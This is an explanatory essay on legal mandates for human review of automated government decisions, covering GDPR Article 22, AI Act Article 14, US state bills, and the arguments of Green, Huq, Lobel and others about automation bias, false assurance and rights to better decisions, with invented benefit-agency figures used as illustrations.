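# The case against human-in-the-loop mandates and the proposed alternatives

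## What human review mandates require and why they exist

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal rule that a person must review or make an automated decision before it takes effect. Such rules now cover decisions about welfare benefits, criminal justice, hiring, health care and policing, and the European Union has had one in its data protection law since 1995. Governments like them because they seem to offer the speed and consistency of software while leaving the final decision to a person. Critics argue that the reviewer often adds little protection and creates some problems. They would rather test systems before use, let people appeal, audit the agencies, or build human judgment into the design.

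In a common arrangement, with figures invented for illustration, an agency uses a computer system to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. The system gets 5,000 of them (5%) wrong, refusing some people who qualify and paying others who do not. A law requires a caseworker to approve each result before it takes effect. The caseworkers do not know which results are wrong. On average, one in every twenty they review is wrong, and it looks much like the other nineteen.

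### Three things called human oversight

The phrase "human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. In the benefits agency they would look like this:

- Routine review: a caseworker looks at every result, or at every result of a given kind (all refusals, say), whether or not the claimant complains.
- Review on request: the system's result takes effect, and a person looks at the case again only if the claimant asks.
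- Control over adoption and design: people decide whether the agency should use the system at all, what data go into it, how certain it must be before it refuses a claim, and which claims it never handles.

The distinction can affect which legal rules apply. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by Shoosmiths, a law firm advising London's local councils, distinguishes between an officer who corrects a model's outputs, a board that chooses which tools to buy, and a resident who tells the council that an output is wrong. Under UK data protection law, the officer's work can trigger the special rules on automated decisions, while the board's choice does not do so directly. The legal scholar Ben Green makes a similar distinction in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He limits the term "human oversight" to human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces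 a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score, excluding public task forces and other ways for people to govern algorithms.

The dispute over mandates is mainly about routine review. Its critics usually want to keep the other two arrangements, and often to strengthen them.

### The forms a mandate takes

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and goes on to argue that these policies create a false sense of security. Twenty-three of the documents were enacted or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned contested American risk scores for criminal justice or child welfare. Green sorted the documents into three groups by their central principle.

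Twenty of the 41, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Many countries outside Europe have followed it, but in different ways. Kenya and Argentina forbid such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them and protect the person afterwards. Twelve of these laws expressly provide for review on request, which lets the person ask for a human to look at the decision again.

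Fourteen documents stress human discretion. The clearest example is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases where the impact is likely to be high or very high. The American documents on risk scores are also in this group. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion about each defendant. The law in the benefits example is of the same kind, because it gives the caseworker the final say.

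The last seven ask for "meaningful" human input because their drafters recognized that a person can be present without contributing to the decision. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Green identifies three conditions in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

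### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22, the European Union's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* (2016), gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

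The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the body of European privacy regulators that first interpreted the GDPR, read the article strictly. Under its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), refusing a social benefit such as housing benefit counts as a legal effect, so the benefits agency would fall within the rule. The agency could not avoid the rule by appointing someone to click "approve", because a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's results with no real influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

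It is less settled whether the article protects everyone or only those who invoke it. The Working Party read it as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that one can also understand it as a right that belongs to the individual. For the agency the difference is large. If the article is a prohibition and no exception applies, all 100,000 claims need a human decision. If it is a right to be invoked, only the claims of people who object do. (The United Kingdom legislated in 2025 to relax its own version, as Shoosmiths explains, and an attempt to weaken the EU's had disappeared from a draft compromise among member states, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a digital-rights group's commentary.)

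### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats oversight as a matter of product safety. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are regulated products or their safety components. Others are used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III, including education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Annex III also covers eligibility for essential public benefits, so the agency's system would be high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of AI.

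The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider (roughly, the developer) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias.

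An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. In the benefits agency, every override either corrects one of the 5,000 wrong results or overturns one of the 95,000 right ones. Suppose the caseworkers correct half of the wrong results but also overturn 1% of the right ones. That leaves 2,500 uncaught errors and adds 950 new ones, for a total of 3,450 that year, down from 5,000. If they overturn 3% of the right results instead, the total rises to 5,350, and the review has made things worse. Because right results outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, overturning about 2.6% of them is enough to cancel the benefit of correcting half the errors.

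Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a caseworker might approve a refusal although a payslip in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. In an error of omission, she might overlook a missing document because the system raised no alert. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias is much older than current AI and well documented in aviation. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Tiredness, workload, training and screen layout can all contribute to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the Act, because the provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but many of its causes lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer's own duty, under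 Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, with measures in proportion to the risk, but it does not generally require someone to approve each result. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The caseworker rule in the benefits example is therefore stricter than Article 14.

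None of this binds anyone yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were to start applying that August. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. That deadline applies to the benefits agency if it already runs its system.

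The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of that update. The postponement did not change the wording of Article 14, according to the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, a new clause allows the Commission to limit how the article applies to AI in certain regulated products where other safety law protects people at least as well.

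### The American bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, and the activity there is mostly in the states. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an overview of legislation on technology and work, describes a sector-by-sector surge in human-in-the-loop bills since 2025, mainly in health care, education, criminal justice and public services. The least demanding bills require only some human presence. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice requires "human involvement" in critical decisions, and a Kentucky law from the same year makes review of public-sector decisions depend on the risk or the type of use.

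Other bills try to give the reviewer real power. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let health workers reject a clinical system's output when, in their professional judgment, doing so is in the patient's interest. A California employment bill goes further and would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about a worker, so that the decision does not rest on the algorithm's recommendation. Texas has gone further still and banned the use of algorithms to deny health-care benefits. Washington State instead passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health-care benefit.

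The wording of these mandates varies widely. Khan found bills that call for "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention", and it is often unclear whether a human is involved by default or only on request.

### What legislators hoped for

Most of these rules stem from an old difficulty in public administration, which Green traces through the study of courts, welfare offices, schools and police departments. People want officials to treat everyone by the same rules, but also to notice when a case does not fit them. Software seemed to offer consistency, and research from the 2010s suggested that algorithms could make some predictions more accurately than public servants. But several systems in welfare, policing and education had high error rates, and a system that follows fixed rules cannot adapt to situations its designers did not foresee.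 Including a human in the decision looked like a way to get both the consistency of software and the flexibility of human judgment.

The most obvious reason for requiring human review was the hope that the reviewer would catch errors. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight, together with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. In a benefits agency, for example, a caseworker might notice that the system has counted one month's wages twice.

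A human reviewer can also consider individual circumstances when the system has applied its rules correctly. For example, a claimant's income may exceed the limit for a single month because an employer paid overdue wages all at once. A caseworker with some discretion can ask whether the limit was meant for such a case.

Legislators also appealed to dignity, the idea that no one should have a serious matter decided without another person considering it. Research that Green cites found that people consider it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and protesters against one such tool carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, relatedly, that the legislators behind Article 14 may have chosen to tolerate some human error so long as the power to decide does not pass to machines. If so, a mandate could be worth having even if it made decisions somewhat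 less accurate.

Mandates are also meant to make someone answerable for the result. If a caseworker must approve each refusal, the claimant has an official to ask for reasons, and a supervisor or court has someone to question. People disagree about how far this accountability should go. One of the California bills in Khan's overview would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, so a worker could be in the loop without being liable for that harm. Unions also have an interest in the mandates, because a task that legally requires a person is harder to automate.

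The caseworker needs different things to fulfill each of these hopes. To catch errors, she has to tell wrong results from right ones fairly reliably and change few of the right ones. To take account of circumstances, she needs facts that the system lacks and time to read them. Dignity seems to require that she really consider the claim, though perhaps not that her answer be better than the machine's. She can hardly be held accountable for a result she had no power to change. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors would therefore seriously weaken the case for review as a way to catch errors, but it would not by itself refute the other reasons for it.

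## The argument that mandated review gives false assurance

If the caseworkers in the benefits agency cannot tell wrong results from right ones, the agency pays for a review that does not stop errors. Green argues that the review also does harm, because other people rely on it. He finds two flaws in the policies he surveyed. First, people cannot reliably do the checking that the policies assume. Second, as a result, requiring a human check makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency adopts a system that it should have repaired or rejected. When the system then harms someone, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the person who approved the result.

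Green supports the first flaw by arguing that the conditions for "meaningful" review either do not help or are very hard to meet. Judges already have the authority to disagree with risk scores, and in several American jurisdictions they have often used it to detain people despite a recommendation to release them. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand the system led people in some experiments to trust its recommendations more, even when these were wrong. Telling reviewers to weigh all the information is also unreliable, because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. These studies predate today's AI systems, but *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the social psychologist Spatola (2026), reports a similar effect with AI assistance. People relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and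 were less able to spot even obvious errors when those systems later gave wrong guidance.

### Why a better machine is harder to check

Green draws part of his explanation from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", including checking that the automatic system is working. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the irony that a company brings in an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it works.

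In government, an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then relies on the same staff for quality control. Suppose, to use invented figures, that caseworkers deciding alone would get 8% of claims wrong and the system 5%, and that their errors are independent. They would disagree on 12,200 of the 100,000 claims, and the caseworkers would be right about 4,600 of these and the system about 7,600. A caseworker who overrides the system whenever she disagrees raises the error rate to her own 8%, while one who never overrides it leaves the rate at 5%. She improves on the system only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

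Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and the reviewer often cannot see how the system reached its result. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes an extreme case in which a hospital uses a tool because it detects tumours from pixel patterns no doctor can see, and then asks a doctor to verify what it found.

The mismatch is sometimes less severe. A system that is better on average can still be worse on some claims, and a caseworker may have a payslip that the system never received. But the general pattern fits Bainbridge's worry. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015)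 finds a related irony in five legal case studies, on subjects from railway safety to robocalls. Lawmakers responded to a problem with automation by simply adding or removing a person, which left the value they wanted to protect more vulnerable or their goal further away.

### How a check makes a system look safe

The second argument against the mandates is that having a reviewer gives officials and the public false assurance. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Its human services department has said that the tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own discretion. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support to give job seekers, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm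 a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review.

Green thinks that officials who want frequent overrides misunderstand their problem. If they do not trust the system's accuracy, they should improve it, and if the system omits a relevant factor, they should add it. If they can do neither, they should stop using the system.

This objection would stand even if reviewers were good at the job, because review can correct a system's results but cannot settle whether an agency should have the system. A perfect reviewer would catch every false match from a police facial recognition system, but many critics object to such systems because they expand surveillance, and a system that made no errors would expand it at least as much.

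The claim that mandates cause agencies to adopt bad systems has less support. Green gives examples of officials citing human discretion to defend a tool, but he does not compare agencies that are under a mandate with agencies that are not. He also observes that high-stakes government algorithms typically had a human making the final decision already, which suggests that some agencies would have adopted their systems even without a mandate. An evaluation he cites found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors, so the department's assurance was not wholly false.

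### The *Loomis* case

Green's most detailed example of false assurance is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the decision that let judges consider COMPAS scores. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales but warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, as a reason for ruling out probation.

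When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, holding that the score "was not determinative" because other independent factors supported the decision.

Green sees a contradiction here. The court approved of risk scores because they might improve sentencing, but a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. A judge who may use a score only to support a sentence he would have passed anyway has no reason to use it. The court also required each COMPAS score to come with a list of warnings, so judges learn both that the tool is reliable enough to be useful and that it may be inaccurate or biased.

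On a more charitable reading, "not determinative" means only that the score must never be sufficient by itself. Judges can then obey the rule and still let the score change some sentences, just as a strong reference may tip a close hiring decision though no employer would hire on the reference alone. This reading doesn't fit the case very well, though, because the judge had said that the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence, and Green reads the court as relying on that statement. Nobody could check the statement, perhaps not even the judge. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated decisions, apparently without realising it.

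### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that mandates, which legislators hoped would make someone answerable for each decision, often make the wrong person answerable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system.

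Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

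Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers. In 2021 the police chief said on national television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" but "a horrible investigation", and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. By Green's account, the chief had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects, although researchers had found that such systems were less accurate on Black faces. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were the ones who had chosen to use such a system.

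The Detroit case is weaker evidence for Green's claim that people cannot check machines. He describes the match as clearly incorrect, so a competent investigator could presumably have caught it, and he accepts that the officers could have been more thorough. The case is better evidence about responsibility, because the people who chose an unreliable system could talk about its failure as if only the officers had made a decision.

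Reviewers can also face blame whatever they do. Htin describes how this happens to social workers who use predictive systems in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the system's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### Reviewers in name only

Some reviewers cannot change the result. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after the designers' word for a feature that survives only as ornament, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns someone away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, but the applicant sees a person and assumes that a good enough argument might work. Similarly, a benefits claimant could spend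 weeks pleading with a caseworker who cannot alter a refusal. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also argue that the public cannot properly debate whether to automate a decision if it believes that a person still makes it. They accept that a human face can be useful, for example when someone must deliver a grave medical prognosis.

Some laws give organisations a reason to create the appearance of human review. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency can add a nominal reviewer and claim that the article does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the person affected loses the article's safeguards, including any right to obtain human intervention. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) called such a reviewer "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions" and proposed seven criteria for telling real involvement from rubber-stamping. The European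 regulators' guidance rules this out, but enforcing it requires finding out what the reviewer actually does, and the agency's records may show only that she approved each result.

Wilson and colleagues call the wider practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Vendors and commentators mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look good, without disclosing its possible drawbacks. Besides the wording of the GDPR, they point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies another reason to say that a human was involved.

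They also blame the phrase "human in the loop" itself. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person in that loop can steer it. A decision on a benefit claim does not normally loop back in this way. Someone "in the loop" may only be receiving information, as when people keep a colleague in the loop about a project. The paper is about language, though, and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

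Spatola sees a similar risk in American government. States such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are combining human review with impact assessments and inventories of AI systems, which he considers real progress. But agencies often introduce these systems to save time, and productivity targets encourage officials to accept results instead of examining them. Even if an agency discloses its system, completes the assessment and keeps an official with the formal power to intervene, the review might still be "procedural theater".

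### Setting standards for reviewers

Much of this evidence could instead support improving human review, particularly if nobody would otherwise check the decision. If reviewers lack time, information or authority, the law could require organisations to provide them.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, take roughly this view. They describe "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and want organisations to test whether reviewers are able to review instead of just recording that a review took place. Reviewers would have a minimum amount of time, access to the original evidence, and a clear way to override or escalate a result. One suggested measure is how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

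Planted errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is hard to tell from the more obvious measure, the override rate. Some regulatory guidance warns that a reviewer who agrees with the system too often may not really be deciding, but as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a high approval rate can reflect either a good system or an empty review. The benefits system is right 95% of the time, so a perfect caseworker would agree with it on 95% of claims, and one who never opened a file would agree on 100%. Suppose the agency plants 200 wrong results among a year's claims. If the caseworkers catch only 10, the agency knows that its assurance is false. If they catch 150, the review is finding errors, though the agency would still need to count the correct results that they overturn.

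Htin would enforce similar standards through negligence law. An organisation would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the task around what people can do. Htin draws on a classification of human roles by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, and suggests, for example, that a sentencing system might require judges to enter their reasoning before they see the risk score. Negligence liability would also answer part of the complaint about blame, because an injured person could hold the organisation responsible for setting up a check that could not work.

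Such standards are hard to write. Schwemer and Koivisto complain in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Article 14 of the AI Act already assumes that the people who oversee a system have "almost superhuman capacities." A stricter standard could also require more than people can do.

Green accepts that human review can improve, but treats how much as an open empirical question. For instance, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has helped in experiments. He doubts that such measures can be enough, partly because automation bias survives training. It is also unclear what a good reviewer should achieve, because governments want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the person. If a caseworker pays a claimant whose overdue wages took him over the income limit, supervisors might disagree about whether that is good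 judgment or unequal treatment. Finally, Green thinks that a perfect reviewer might make matters worse where a system violates people's rights, because effective quality control would help an agency defend a system it should not have.

That last point is a strong objection to police facial recognition but a much weaker one to the benefits system. Few people object in principle to software that compares a claimant's income with a limit. If caseworkers caught nearly all of its errors and rarely overturned correct results, the public's confidence would be justified and most of the second flaw Green describes would disappear. For a system like this one, his argument depends heavily on how well reviewers perform.

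Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that any human review they propose works, and would presume that it does not until they do. He does not want to remove the reviewers and let the algorithm decide alone. People who want standards for reviewers are asking for much the same tests. The harder disagreement is whether, when nobody has run such a test, human review is a good enough precaution in the meantime or the agency should have to do without the algorithm. Green surveyed existing policies and found none that required such a test before a system went into use.

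## The argument for the better decision, human or machine

Green worries most about agencies adopting systems they should have rejected. Other critics of the mandates worry instead that the law will keep people making decisions that machines would make better. In their view, an agency owes a claimant a good decision, and it does not matter in itself whether a caseworker or a computer makes it.

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is the most thorough statement of this view. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds nothing that justifies a general right to a human decision. His argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, bail and sentencing, but not most trials. He also points out that people choose the goals and training data of every such system, so every system would already satisfy a right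 to "some human involvement". The right makes a difference only if it requires a person to decide, or reconsider, after the machine has classified someone.

### Four possible grounds for a human decision

Huq's first argument is about overall accuracy. American courts say that due process guards against mistaken decisions, but they have never guaranteed anyone a correct decision. Proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" still allows some wrongful convictions. The law requires a procedure that keeps the error rate acceptably low over many cases, and Huq thinks machines will often achieve a lower rate than people. He cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases, which estimated that letting a model decide whom to release could cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%. A machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race, but so may a judge's, and Huq expects the judge to make more errors.

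The next ground Huq considers is people's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Some may want to take part even if it changes nothing, but he doubts that a human official always treats them with more respect than a machine does. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a busy stranger judge her than to deal with a machine. He suggests that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

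A better reason for wanting to take part is that it can change the result. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that reviewers also overturn correct results, so total errors may rise. He has similar doubts about review on request, because people with weak claims appeal too. He adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so anything else the claimant says is irrelevant. If the system lacks a relevant fact, he argues, the agency should add it for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

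Taylor's problem was that the system had the wrong information about her, not that the agency had failed to consider an unusual circumstance. The point about fixed facts does not address this, because even the strictest rule gives the wrong answer when applied to the wrong facts.

Huq's main example of harm from discretion is federal sentencing. He treats the sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. This evidence is more about consistency than accuracy, and Huq acknowledges that calling a disparity unjustified requires some view of what punishment is for.

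The third ground is individual treatment. Perhaps the state should give people reasons and judge them on their own conduct, not on statistics about people like them. Huq answers that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. Human judgment also relies on generalisations.

Huq finds one narrow difference, which he explains with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this can sensibly bet that the screen is blue now, but someone who looks has better evidence in one respect, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. The difference matters when the state punishes people for what they have done. If punishment depended on statistics about their group, they would have less reason to behave well. But most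 government systems make predictions, and Huq sees no similar objection to using statistics to predict.

Finally, Huq considers effects on others. Requiring a person can restrain the state by making a power harder to use, and he accepts that this might justify keeping people involved in lethal drone strikes. Human decisions might also limit uncritical trust in machines, offset the power of organisations that hold a lot of data, and let legal rules develop from case to case. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to address them. Regular audits, for example, would catch complacency more reliably than sporadic individual complaints.

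Even if all of this is right, it does not rule out every mandate. A legislature can require human review because it is useful, without believing that anyone has a right to it. Huq says a human decision may sometimes be a useful part of an institution's design. He also thinks machines should not decide where there is nothing sound to predict or where the decision involves moral judgment. He mentions teacher evaluation, where critics say there is no good measure of a teacher's contribution.

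### The right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves those details for later work. In court, a claimant would challenge the system instead of demanding a human decision, perhaps by arguing that the agency had trained it on faulty records. If she won, the natural remedy would be a repaired system and new decisions for everyone affected.

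Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020), argues that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to harms that come from design choices, and recommends combining regulation in advance with group litigation afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) explains that a class action becomes easier when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, because everyone it harms may have the same complaint, and harder when AI treats each person differently. A class action therefore seems easier against a benefits system that applies one rule to 100,000 claims.

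Statisticians use "calibrated" in a narrower sense than Huq does. For them, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose the benefits system gives 1,000 claimants a 20% chance of qualifying. It is calibrated at that score if about 200 of them qualify. If 400 qualify, its estimate is too low.

A system can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a group. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 claimants are employees and 200 are self-employed, and 100 in each group qualify. The total is 200, as predicted, but the system gives self-employed claimants a 20% chance of qualifying when half of them do. They would have a strong complaint under Huq's right, and a caseworker reading one file at a time would probably never notice the problem.

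Calibration is also a weak guarantee on its own. If 70% of all claimants qualify, a system that gave every claimant a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding claims. And if the agency in the example refuses everyone with a 20% score, it wrongly refuses 200 people, even though the system correctly predicted what share of that group would qualify.

### Are people too hard on machines?

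In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions "whether by humans or by machines". That reading is somewhat broader than Huq's proposal, which covers only decisions suited to machines. Coglianese sees the practical task as making sure that agencies design their systems carefully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly.

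Coglianese also doubts that the public will always prefer a person. eBay offers an automated service for disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who use it are more likely to use eBay again than customers who never have a dispute. He thinks people who wait years for an agency's decision might welcome automation too, and might one day demand a right to it. However, the stakes are much lower in a dispute over an online purchase than in a decision to take away someone's housing support.

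Woods argues in *Robophobia* that the preference for human deciders is often a prejudice, which he calls robophobia and defines as "a bias against robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders". In one survey he cites, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven car for the same conduct, and awarded the victim more in damages. In 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, Arizona's governor shut down the programme. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no comparable change. Woods sees the demand for a human in the loop as another symptom of robophobia, because it puts human involvement ahead of results.

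Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Arizona had few self-driving cars, so a fair comparison would use deaths per mile. Woods also cites Tesla's report of one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, against a national average of one for every 492,000. But these are the company's own figures, and they do not show how safe the software would be alone, because a human driver was supervising the cars.

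It can also be reasonable to react more strongly to a machine's error. A caseworker who misreads a payslip affects the claims on her desk, while the same fault in software may affect every claim. Woods accepts that one bad algorithm used in millions of decisions does more damage than one bad official. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call the stronger reaction "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it among the causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms. They treat that reluctance as an apparent mistake when the algorithm is known to do better than people, but it may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which does better.

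### A right to automation

The legal scholar Orly Lobel goes further than Huq. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she argues that people should sometimes have a right to an automated decision, and that organisations should have a matching duty to automate. In her view, the law should even forbid human involvement where it would bring back error and bias. A regulator could require the use of an automated medical system once it proved safer for patients, or courts could treat a failure to automate as negligence.

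Lobel's complaint about current law is that it examines the failures of machines without asking how often people fail. (She supports the California governor's vetoes of bills to require safety operators in self-driving trucks.) In *Automation Rights* (2024), she proposes comparing people and machines on six axes:

- present performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
- ability to serve more people;
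- opacity, and how well each can explain a decision;
- how easily others can trace and detect failures;
- prospects for learning and improvement;
- the liability rules that apply to each.

The list usefully goes beyond accuracy, but it gives no way to weigh the axes against each other. For example, the benefits system might be faster and more consistent than the caseworkers but worse at explaining a refusal.

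Her main example of people accepting automation is aviation, where she describes autopilot as the gold standard in harsh weather. International rules also let aircraft fly as little as 1,000 feet above or below each other if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The law here requires a machine to do a dangerous task, but it is a poor precedent for banning human intervention because the pilots remain in the cockpit and can take over if the equipment fails.

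### Who has to prove what

Everyone who makes this argument says the decision should go to whichever decides better, the human or the machine. But someone has to show which one that is, and the evidence will often be inconclusive.

In the earlier invented example, the benefits system gets 5% of claims wrong and caseworkers alone get 8% wrong. To check this, experts re-examine 400 decisions by each and find 20 errors by the system and 32 by the caseworkers, which matches those rates. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. By the usual standard of one in twenty, the agency has not proved that the system is better. Whether the caseworkers keep the job on this evidence therefore depends on whether the law presumes in favour of people or of automation.

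Lobel wants better methods of comparison and more public oversight, but *Automation Rights* sets no threshold for how large or certain the machine's advantage must be. She criticises a proposal by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale to make some AI systems unlawful until their developers show that the systems are accurate and fair, among other things.

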